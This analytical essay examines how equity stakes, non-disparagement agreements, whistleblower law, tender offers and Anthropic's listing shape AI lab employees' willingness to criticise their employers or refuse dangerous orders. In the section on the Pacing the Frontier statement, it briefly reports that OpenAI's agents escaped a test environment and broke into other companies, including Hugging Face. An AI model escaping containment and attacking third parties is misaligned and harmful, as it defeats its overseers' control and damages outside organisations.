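A fairer test would follow people who left before May 2024 and compare how often each criticised OpenAI in the year before the release and the year after. Some had left within their first year and so had no vested units to lose. If people with vested units became much more critical after the release and those without did not, the clawback would be the likely reason.

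### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic also had secret non-disparagement agreements, though it did not use them to threaten vested equity. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that he knew from private information that the company had asked at least some employees to sign them and had offered at least one a significant financial incentive to do so. He was not aware of Anthropic withholding vested equity.

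Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that the company had never tied non-disparagement agreements to vested equity. It had included them by default in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States, but had decided that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" on this point. He also said that Anthropic would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

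Habryka objected that the agreements he had seen clearly barred employees from discussing them. A former employee who left in mid-2022 confirmed that his agreement had explicitly done so. McCandlish, in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, then wrote that Anthropic was "not claiming" that it had never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement, and that it would still honour mutual ones. At least one person who left in 2023 never received an offer of a confidential agreement.

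These terms were fairly ordinary. One startup founder checked two standard severance letters, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and found a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause in each. But companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, and someone who refuses it gives up perhaps a few weeks' or months' pay that she has not yet earned, while someone leaving OpenAI could have lost several years of pay that she had already earned.

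The employee who left Anthropic in 2022 had no vested equity at stake, but he kept his agreement secret for two years and spoke about it only after the company said he could. Some of OpenAI's former staff may also have stayed quiet because they had given their word.

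## Staff who spoke out or left, June 2024 to summer 2026

In the two years after the exit agreements came to light, employees of AI labs repeatedly and publicly warned about what their companies were doing. Some had already resigned and had no unvested equity to lose. Of those who still had unvested equity, by far the largest group signed a statement that their employers supported.

### The Right to Warn letter

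On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They were current and former researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *In public letter, former OpenAI researchers urge increased transparency on AI risks* (2024). The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it. The signers complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signers feared were not yet illegal.

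They asked the labs to let staff criticise them over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with their vested equity. They also wanted an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and protection for people who went public after other channels had failed.

Six of the thirteen signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who gave his name. DeepMind staff receive Alphabet stock, which a letter like this could hardly affect. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees who signed, had risked nearly $2 million by refusing the exit agreement, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). By June, OpenAI had promised not to cancel former staff's vested units.

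The forfeiture effect would produce this pattern, since the people who withheld their names were the ones with jobs and unvested units at OpenAI. But there were only four of them, and an employee with no equity might also withhold her name when criticising her boss.

### Resigning and starting again elsewhere

Sutskever and Leike had resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* linked their departures to growing concern about the company's safety policies. Resigning could be very expensive. If a safety researcher left that month with unvested units worth $1 million at the $86 billion tender price, those units would have been worth nearly $10 million by May 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion. This estimate ignores dilution and caps.

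However, a skilled researcher could get new equity from a rival. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks, and Sutskever founded his own lab. William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, who had both signed the Right to Warn letter, appear as Anthropic staff in a July 2026 list of names that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Someone who moves to a lab whose shares then rise faster may end up richer than if they had stayed. They also gain if customers trust their old employer less, so they have a financial interest in criticizing it after they move. Leike criticized OpenAI before he announced his move.

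Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, resigned in October 2024 and did not join another lab. He wrote that he wanted to be less biased, and that people were right to question policy ideas from the industry because of its financial conflicts of interest.

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns, according to Sayidali and colleagues. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. But colleagues who believed her had reason to think they could lose their jobs and unvested equity if they objected.

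### The former employees' court brief

The twelve former OpenAI employees tried to join Musk's lawsuit in April 2025 through Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*). They filed an amicus brief, which outsiders use to offer a court information or arguments. They accused OpenAI of betraying its original nonprofit mission (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*) and argued that it would "fundamentally violate its mission" if the nonprofit gave up control of the business (Slashdot, 2025, *Ex-OpenAI Staffers File Amicus Brief Opposing the Company's For-Profit Transition*).

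It is unclear how many of the twelve still owned units. Those who did were arguing against their own financial interest, because the restructuring would make it easier for OpenAI to raise money, and it eventually removed the cap on their returns. They had no unvested units to forfeit, but OpenAI still decided who could sell in a tender offer.

The judge refused to accept the brief because it made factual claims and did not help with the legal questions she had to decide, according to *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI*. Less than two weeks after the filing, former employees signed the Not For Private Gain letter with Hinton, Russell and others, and they also sent it to the nonprofit's board (Fortune).

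Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright signed both the Right to Warn letter and the brief, so adding up the signatures overstates how many former employees publicly criticised OpenAI.

### Google and OpenAI staff side with a competitor

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a "supply chain risk" and tried to get Google and OpenAI to allow the uses Anthropic had refused. Employees of both companies urged their leaders in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", to stand together and refuse too.

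More than 160 Google employees had signed the open letter calling for limits on military AI by 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The total across Google and OpenAI later reached nearly a thousand (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The organisers checked that signers were genuine but let them stay anonymous.

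Most of these people presumably held equity in a company that could have won business because a competitor refused it. But they had little money at stake in the contract itself. If it had added $500 million to the value of an $800 billion company, an engineer with $4 million of equity would have gained $2,500. A lasting quarrel with the government could have cost her far more, because a company that the Pentagon treats as a risk may lose other customers too.

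The signers wrote that the Pentagon was trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The same is true inside a lab. An engineer who would refuse a dangerous order if hundreds of colleagues did the same needs to know that those colleagues exist, and a letter is an easy way to find out before anyone gives the order.

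### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The statement had 1,324 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026).

The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. They did not ask any lab to slow down now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quoted Peter Wildeford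 of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

People with very different views could sign this. Micah Carroll of OpenAI said the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute accused the signers of "softpedaling" the danger. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed in part but thought fewer people would have signed a more strongly worded letter. He was probably right, but the vague wording also makes it hard to tell what signers would accept if a slowdown threatened their own lab.

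akrolsmir's copy of the list, made on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatures, of which 267 are anonymous. The split between companies is more informative than the total.

| Company | Signers on 28 July | Anonymous | Anonymous share | Rough share of staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 128 | 24% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 58 | 18% | 3.3% |
| Google | 191 | 67 | 35% | 1.9% |
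| Meta | 62 | 11 | 18% | not estimated |

The last column comes from a count that Mowshowitz quotes. It was made that evening, using headcounts from LinkedIn and slightly higher numbers of signers. It compares Google's signers with the staff of Google DeepMind, but some of those signers work elsewhere in Google, so DeepMind's true rate is lower.

Google's staff were less willing to sign than Anthropic's or OpenAI's, and more likely to hide their names. If fear for their equity had kept people from signing, Google's staff should have been the most willing, because Alphabet's value depends less on AI than that of the other two companies. The employer's attitude explains this better. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed along with several co-founders, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios'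 *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her boss, so she had little reason to fear for her job or her unvested shares. Anthropic also attracts people who already worry about AI, which could by itself explain its high rate of signing.

Still, nearly a quarter of Anthropic's signers stayed anonymous. They may have disliked publicity, or worried about future employers or a visa.

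### What a slowdown would cost a shareholder

Signing also risked little money because the statement asked only for the tools that would make a joint slowdown possible. Suppose an engineer owns $4 million of equity in her lab. If the lab halts its best model alone and customers move to competitors, it might lose half its value, and she would lose $2 million. If every lab slows down together, hers keeps its customers and competitive position, but its profits arrive later. That might reduce its value by a tenth, which would cost her $400,000. If there is a one-in-four chance that governments would ever use the tools, her expected loss falls to $100,000.

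A joint slowdown could even make her richer, because labs spend heavily to keep up with each other and slowing down together would let them all spend less. Competition law restricts agreements between rivals for much the same reason, and Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the statement, acknowledged that a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. Some opponents dismissed the statement as a scheme to protect profits.

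But the engineer's loss could be much larger than a tenth. Investors pay high prices for AI labs because they expect rapid growth, and a general slowdown would delay that growth at every lab. If it cut every lab's value by 60%, she would lose $2.4 million, more than if her lab had halted alone. Any shares she owned in competitors would fall too. Axios reported that roughly 40% of the US stock market was tied to expectations about AI, so her retirement savings might also lose value. A slowdown among the leading labs would also give the makers of free, downloadable models time to catch up.

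The Anthropic staff who signed would have been especially exposed financially. They signed four months before their company listed, and on Mowshowitz's reading of its share prospectus, its business plan depends on AI that improves itself, which the statement proposes to pace. Some of them may have accepted the financial risk. Others may have assumed that governments would never act, or that a coordinated slowdown would hurt Anthropic less than its rivals.

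None of this shows how the signatories would react if their own lab stopped while others carried on. They wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. That may be true, but any of them could also use it later as an argument against a halt. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the statement and later wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). By then, OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier-model development because of the Hugging Face breach, but a brief, partial pause costs shareholders little.

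### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, extended the state's whistleblower protections to some AI lab employees who report a danger that is not illegal. According to the text on FindLaw, a frontier developer may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a catastrophic risk to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and may not retaliate if they do. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

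SB 53 protects employees who report a danger only if it could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents can report such a danger, and it is unclear how many engineers that includes. Any employee can report a violation of the law itself. SB 53 does not protect anyone for going to the press.

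SB 53 also covers decisive actions poorly. It covers cyberattacks that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not those that a person directs, however large. If a lab's leaders told staff to use its model to sabotage a competitor, an engineer could not report this as a catastrophic risk. She would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report a crime or refuse to take part in one. She might have no protection if the leaders' plan was legal.

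SB 53's whistleblower section does not mention equity or share sales. An employee whom the company shuts out of a sale can still sue for "any harm suffered", according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), and might persuade a court that this includes lost shares. A court can also order a temporary remedy while the case continues. If that kept her in her job, her equity would presumably keep vesting. The state penalty is trivial for a large lab. Greenberg Traurig puts the maximum at $1 million per violation, but LawAI thinks that this applies to other parts of SB 53 and that the fine for retaliation is $10,000.

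The proposed federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) is broader. It would protect former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and they could report a substantial danger to public safety if the company had failed to respond appropriately. No contract could waive these rights. Its sponsors said restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged reports to the government (Office of Sen. Coons (2025)).

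An employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses. The bill doesn't mention equity or share sales either. But it forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from keeping a former employee out of a tender offer because she had reported a danger.

Lost equity is a harder problem. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think the bill would probably let an employee recover vested equity and count unvested equity as part of her lost pay. But they describe the case law on unvested equity as thin and contested, and one court recently held that stock options are not wages. They want Congress to name equity in the bill.

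An engineer who reports a danger could be ruined financially if equity doesn't count as pay. Gitau and colleagues put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If an engineer wins her case two years after her dismissal, double pay for those years comes to about $2.2 million if equity counts and $1.1 million if it doesn't. If the shares she would have received in those years are worth $5 million by then, she would have to claim the rest as damages, which courts often consider speculative.

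The bill would not protect someone who refused an order or went to the press. As of June 2026, it was still in the Senate committee that received it in May 2025 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). A House draft from that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included its own section against retaliation. In July, House members drew on the draft to introduce the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill that proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Eleven AI bills passed committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

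### The people who said nothing

About nine in ten of Anthropic's employees had not signed Pacing the Frontier by the end of its first day, although their chief executive had. Some presumably had not seen it. Others may have thought it too weak or too alarmist, or trusted Anthropic to handle the problem without them. Employees on visas had another reason to be cautious in any public dispute, since they might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs. Gitau and colleagues point out that the federal bill would not reduce that risk.

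Employees who raise a concern internally and get what they want also stay out of the public record. Former employees are overrepresented in it because they have less to lose and more freedom to talk. Inferring the effect of equity from the people who speak publicly is therefore risky.

If 40 employees of a lab criticised it in public, 30 with little unvested equity and 10 with a lot, the public could not tell from those numbers whether equity had kept others quiet. Perhaps 100 people in each group were worried, and equity kept many of those with a lot of it from speaking out. Or perhaps 300 people with little unvested equity and 100 with a lot were worried, and one in ten of each group spoke out, so equity had no effect on who stayed silent. An anonymous survey could distinguish these cases if it asked staff how worried they were, whether they had said so publicly, and how much of their equity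 had not yet vested.

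## Staff stakes become cash and public stock, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, more than 600 people sold OpenAI equity worth $6.6 billion. In November 2026, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq, and its employees could look up the price of their shares every day. Employees who have sold part of their stake for cash have less to lose if their lab halts its model, but both companies limited how much employees could sell and when.

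### OpenAI's tender offer of October 2025

The buyers valued OpenAI at $500 billion, nearly six times its valuation in the 2023 tender offer. About 75 people sold $30 million each, the most OpenAI allowed. Together they received $2.25 billion, about a third of the total, and the other sellers averaged roughly $8 million each.

OpenAI let people sell only equity that they had held for at least two years. The sellers had therefore all received it by October 2023, a month before the staff revolt, and many of them had presumably signed the letter. If we ignore dilution, units worth $1 million at the 2023 tender price would have sold for $5.8 million. The letter turned out to be very profitable for them, though nobody could have known that at the time.

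An engineer who joined in early 2024 had also seen her units multiply in value but could not sell any. People who reached the $30 million limit could not sell more, even if they had units left. OpenAI decided who could sell and how much, as it had under its earlier contracts.

### The end of the profit cap

Later that month OpenAI completed its restructuring. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Ordinary shares replaced the capped units. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint the directors and received about 26% of the company. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

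The cap had probably been too high to matter for most staff. Before dilution, the units of an engineer who joined at the $27 billion valuation of mid-2023 would have been worth about 32 times their original value by May 2026, when OpenAI was worth $852 billion. But units received at a $1 billion valuation would have been worth more than 800 times their original value. Even after heavy dilution, that is well above the 100-times cap that the first investors had accepted.

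So the restructuring mattered most to OpenAI's longest-serving staff, who were also likely to hold senior positions. Without the cap, they could keep gaining however powerful the company became, but they would lose as much from a halt as before.

### Rival offers and faster vesting

Altman said in June 2025 that Meta, which was building a new AI lab, had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Several researchers moved to Meta over the following weeks, including Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of the new lab. Lucas Beyer, who also moved, denied receiving a bonus of that size.

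Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, and that he would not match individual offers because it was unfair to pay one person many times more than an equally skilled colleague. The people who stayed may have cared more about Anthropic's mission than about money, but staying was also an excellent investment. Investors had valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion that March, and at its offer price in November 2026 it was worth about 18 times as much. Each share gained less because Anthropic had issued many new ones in between.

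Offers like Meta's weaken the forfeiture effect for the people who receive them. If a researcher has $5 million of unvested equity and a rival offers her $10 million to join, she can resign over a dangerous order and end up with more money. But few people at a lab get such offers. Someone who runs safety tests or maintains a computing cluster may be just as important to a decisive action and not have one.

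Competition for researchers also led labs to offer more equity and bonuses that staff would lose by leaving. In August 2025 OpenAI reportedly gave about 1,000 researchers and engineers special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, paid over two years. An employee who resigned after six months would have given up three quarters of the money.

OpenAI also made its vesting schedule more generous. It cut the one-year cliff to six months in April 2025 and removed it in December, so that new employees would take risks without fearing that they would lose their jobs before any equity vested. A grant of $2.4 million over four years now vests at $50,000 a month. If OpenAI fired an engineer with that grant after five months for objecting to an order, she would keep $250,000, whereas under either earlier cliff she would have kept nothing. She would still lose the other $2.15 million.

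### Why Anthropic's staff kept their shares

In early 2026 Anthropic arranged for its employees to sell shares at a valuation of $350 billion, but many reportedly kept theirs. By November the company was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price, so the employees who waited were better off financially.

The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's staff expected the share price to rise, since they knew the company well and a listing was a realistic prospect. But employees at ordinary companies also put more of their savings into their employer's stock after good years, and those purchases did not predict better returns. Anthropic's staff had seen several very good years in a row, and it is hard to tell from a single company whether a forecast was accurate or lucky.

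Tax gave some of them another reason to wait. In the United States, a top earner pays federal tax of 37% on the gain from shares she has owned for a year or less, and 20% if she has owned them for longer. On a gain of $1 million, she keeps $630,000 if she sells early and $800,000 if she waits. If the shares cost her almost nothing, their price could fall by 21% before waiting left her worse off. But this can only explain a delay of up to a year, and only for people who had not already owned their shares for longer than that.

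Planned giving could explain a longer delay. A donor who gives away shares held for more than a year pays no tax on the gain and can usually deduct their full market value from her income, within annual limits. If she sells $1 million of shares first, she might have only $800,000 left to give after tax. The deduction also saves her more in a year when her income is unusually high, such as the year of a listing. Anthropic had also offered to match some of its employees' gifts of equity, and many of its early staff came from circles where people give away much of their income.

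Anthropic could test these explanations with its own records. Employees who were waiting for the lower tax rate should have sold their oldest shares and kept the newest. Those who planned to give should have kept about as much as they meant to donate and sold some of the rest. Employees who were simply confident had no reason to sell anything.

Unlike the OpenAI recruits who were not allowed to sell, these employees could have reduced their exposure to the company's value and chose not to. Some of them held so much equity because they already believed that Anthropic should succeed.

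### What employees held at the listing

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on Thursday 19 November (MarketWatch gave the day as Wednesday). They closed their first day at $97.17, according to *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). On Friday they fell almost to the offer price, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and then closed at $88.91 (MarketWatch gave $88.30).

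The table below shows what these prices meant for the 2.8 billion shares covered by employees' options and restricted stock units, and for one employee with 120,000 shares.

| | Price | All employee options and units | 120,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer | $83.00 | $232 billion | $10.0 million |
| Thursday's opening | $111.50 | $312 billion | $13.4 million |
| Thursday's close | $97.17 | $272 billion | $11.7 million |
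| Friday's close (MarketWatch) | $88.30 | $247 billion | $10.6 million |

Between Thursday morning and Friday evening, this pool lost $65 billion, or about $12 million per employee. The wider market was weak, and on Thursday US share indexes reached their lowest level in seven months, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. No decision by Anthropic seems to have caused the fall. Anthropic's staff, who used to learn a new valuation every few months and can now see one every second, will have to get used to changes of this size. At Google, far smaller changes in the share price had affected employees' mood for a day or two.

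Cameron puts the average exercise price of the options at $2.91, so exercising all of them would cost about $5 billion, a small part of the $232 billion. Tax is a much larger deduction. Employees owe income tax on the full value of their restricted stock units when they receive the shares. At $83 a share and the top federal rate of 37%, staff would eventually owe about $32 billion on the units alone. The pool also includes equity that had not yet vested and leaves out shares that staff already owned outright.

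The average of $43.9 million per employee is a poor guide to what a typical employee had. Cameron cites outside estimates by Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire, up to 2,800 had more than $10 million, and 600 early employees had more than $100 million. If these estimates are right, the median of the 5,300 employees had around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

Hill.com's numbers come from a model, and Anthropic has not published its own count. The numbers are at least arithmetically possible. Six hundred people with $100 million each would hold $60 billion, and another 2,200 with $10 million each would hold $22 billion, leaving plenty of the pool for everyone else. But many other distributions would fit the same total, so the figure of 600 is a rough guess.

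### Who could sell, and when

Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reports that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. This fits the first-day limit of 315 million shares for staff and other insiders except the founders. If those 315 million shares were a tenth of the group's holdings, it held about 3.15 billion, slightly more than the pool of options and units.

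An employee with 120,000 vested shares could therefore have sold 12,000 at the opening price for $1.3 million before tax. Her other 108,000 shares, which she could not sell, lost $2.5 million in value by Friday's close.

MarketWatch lists the later releases, which include shares held by investors as well as staff.

| Release date | Maximum number of shares |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
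| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

The lock-up releases more shares about every two weeks after each later earnings report, until none remain locked. It covers about 15.5 billion shares, including options, units and convertible notes. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but that figure does not show how many of those shares staff sold.

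Even after the lock-up ends, US law forbids an employee to trade on important information that the public does not have. If she learns on Monday that Anthropic will halt its best model on Friday, she cannot legally sell her shares on Tuesday unless she had already set up an automatic selling plan. The engineers who prepare a decisive action are therefore among the people least able to protect themselves from its effect on the share price, while colleagues who know nothing about it can sell freely.

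### What a halt would do to a listed lab

The listing also gave Anthropic a lot of cash, which would reduce the financial damage from a halt. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a simultaneous private share sale. Mowshowitz calculated that it already had $131 billion on hand. The two sums come to about $18 per outstanding share, so more than three quarters of the $83 offer price depended on what investors expected the business to earn.

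Gerry Tsoukalas, a professor of AI and management science at Oxford, told Cameron that Anthropic had to grow into a valuation that "assumes it wins at absolutely everything". If a halt let competitors catch up, investors would question that assumption within minutes of the news. They might forgive a halt that ended one training run, because customers would keep paying for existing models, which brought in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Withdrawing a model already in use would cut off some of that income at once.

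Anthropic would still have to pay its bills during a halt. According to Zinner, it had committed to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due within twelve months of 30 September. It had enough cash for a short halt. During a long one, its staff would see the cash run down while the company paid for chips it was not using, and they would know their equity might become worthless.

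Some of Anthropic's suppliers might also press it to resume. Amazon and Google, which owned 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. But suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent. Zinner notes that there is no evidence that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company.

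On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic told investors that it would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not slow frontier development alone, and that any further slowdown had to apply to the whole industry. People who bought shares at $83 could take this into account. If Anthropic halted alone after all, the decision would surprise them, and the share price would probably fall more than if Anthropic had not told them this.

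### Can founders and staff overrule the trust?

All employees except the co-founders receive Class E shares, but it is unclear which decisions the shares let them vote on. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement mentions only "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as "specified protections".

Class E carries no vote on general shareholder matters, where the founders' single Class F share has 50.1% of the vote and the ordinary Class A shares have the other 49.9%. Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in these general votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four, although Zinner notes that one of those seats needs additional approval. Founders and employees therefore cannot elect a majority of the board at an ordinary election, even if they all vote together.

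If Mowshowitz is right that they can overrule the trust, they must be able to change its powers or abolish it. Anthropic has had rules of this kind before. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the company's outside lawyers, described a required supermajority of stockholders that would grow as the technology became more powerful. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that an earlier version of the charter let stockholders alter the trust without the trustees' consent. One way to do so required separate majorities of the founders' voting stock and of an early class of investors' stock.

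By October 2026 this provision was no longer in the charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the LessWrong user loops (2026) examined the version in force just before the listing and found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Turning the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent and supermajorities of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

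The listing makes Mowshowitz's reading plausible. The old rule used investors' preferred stock as a check on the founders, but companies normally convert preferred stock into ordinary shares when they go public. Anthropic would then have needed another group whose approval the founders had to win, and Class E could give employees that role. This is a guess about why Anthropic created the shares, and it is unclear how large a majority of employees such a vote would need.

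If employees do have this power, they probably cannot use it alone, because removing the trust would take votes from both them and the founders. Class E might then protect the trust as often as it threatened it. If the founders wanted to use Anthropic's lead to gain power and the trust's directors stood in the way, employees could vote to keep the trust. But if those directors ordered a halt, founders and employees who disagreed could vote together to remove the trust.

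Either vote would take time, but the trust might learn of some plans early. According to loops, the charter before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before taking certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, presumably so that its directors could step in.

An employee voting on whether to keep a trust that has just ordered a halt may have $10 million of ordinary equity at stake, so she is hardly neutral.

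Staff also get one vote for each ordinary share they own. Normally these votes cannot change a result, because any four of the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote, according to Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*. But if most of the founders cannot agree, their 50.1% is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares. The founders also lose the 50.1% if fewer than three of them remain, for 90 days, in the company that holds it, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If employees turned all their options and units into Class A shares and kept them, they would own about a quarter of that class. If the founders then split over a decisive action, employees' votes could decide a shareholder vote.

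### Giving pledges

Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Each owns about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth $19.9 billion at the offer price. A founder who honored the pledge would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion. She would also keep her part in the founders' majority, because the Class F share does not depend on how much ordinary stock the founders own.

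Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's staff had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to match their donations.

Whether a pledge is binding depends on its form. Someone who has transferred shares to a charity or to a donor-advised fund, an account that can only make charitable grants, cannot take them back. A public promise to give later is much weaker, because US courts often refuse to enforce one unless the donor signed a contract or a charity relied on the promise, for example by starting a building. The founders' pledge, as Lichtenberg reports it, is a statement of intent, and a founder who changed her mind would mainly risk her reputation.

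A pledge reduces a person's own stake in the share price. If a halt cut Anthropic's value in half, a founder who meant to give away 80% would personally lose $2 billion instead of $10 billion. But the causes she supports would lose the other $8 billion, and she may care about them more than about her own fortune.

Anthropic also put 846.8 million shares into a Public Benefit Fund, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. With the shares the founders have pledged, the total for charity is roughly $180 billion. An employee who wanted nothing for herself could still object to a halt because it might take $90 billion away from research on disease or AI safety. She might find this argument easier to make to her colleagues, and to herself, than one about her own savings. The argument could even be correct if the danger that prompted the halt were small enough.

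People who pledge donations because they are worried about AI may also be more willing to halt it. So if pledgers accept a costly halt more readily than their colleagues, the pledge itself may explain little of the difference.

### Departures after the listing

By early December 2026, Anthropic had been public for little more than two weeks, too short a time to show whether wealth would lead its staff to leave. The lock-up also covers former employees, and staff who resign forfeit their unvested equity, so anyone tempted to leave has good reasons to wait at least until the large lock-up release that follows the 2026 results.

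A wave of departures in the spring would be hard to interpret. Some people would leave because they disagreed with the company and could finally afford to say so. Others would retire, start companies or work full time on giving their money away. Exit interviews would help only if people answered honestly. A more useful test would be whether employees who had just been able to sell a lot of stock were more likely to object to decisions while they still worked there.

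OpenAI was still private when Anthropic's shares began trading, so its employees could sell only when the company arranged a sale. This could make the two workforces worth comparing. If staff at both labs faced a similar decision in 2027, many at Anthropic would already have had several chances to sell shares, while OpenAI's newer recruits might have had none.

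## What a stake does to one person's choice

A manager asks an engineer to help release a new model, and she thinks the lab should halt it. If she refuses, the price effect and the forfeiture effect together give her an expected loss of:

q × d × (1 − s) × H + f × U

The first term is the price effect. H is the value of her vested stock, and s is the fraction of it she sold beforehand. The share price falls by a fraction d if the lab halts the model, and q is the chance that her refusal causes the halt. The second term is the forfeiture effect, where U is her unvested stock and f is the chance she loses it by refusing.

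### The cost of refusing alone

An illustrative engineer at Anthropic has $30 million of vested stock and $14 million of unvested stock. Her total is about the average at the offer price. Most employees had less, but both effects shrink in proportion, so someone with a quarter of her holdings would face a quarter of her losses. The split is also roughly realistic. According to EconoTimes, the average included about $16 million per employee in restricted stock units, none of which had met their service condition by 19 November.

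Staff could sell 10% on the first day and can sell another 35% after the company's 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. If our engineer sells everything she can, s is 0.45, and she has $13.5 million in cash before tax and $16.5 million in vested shares. If a halt cuts the price by 40%, those shares lose $6.6 million. But she is one of many people working on the release, and her refusal has perhaps a 1% chance of stopping it, so the price effect is $66,000. If refusing gives her an even chance of losing her unvested stock, the forfeiture effect is $7 million.

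Forfeiture therefore makes up 99% of her expected loss. Whether she can afford to refuse depends almost entirely on f, which her manager largely controls. If the company usually moves objectors to other projects and f is only 0.05, her expected loss falls from about $7.1 million to under $800,000.

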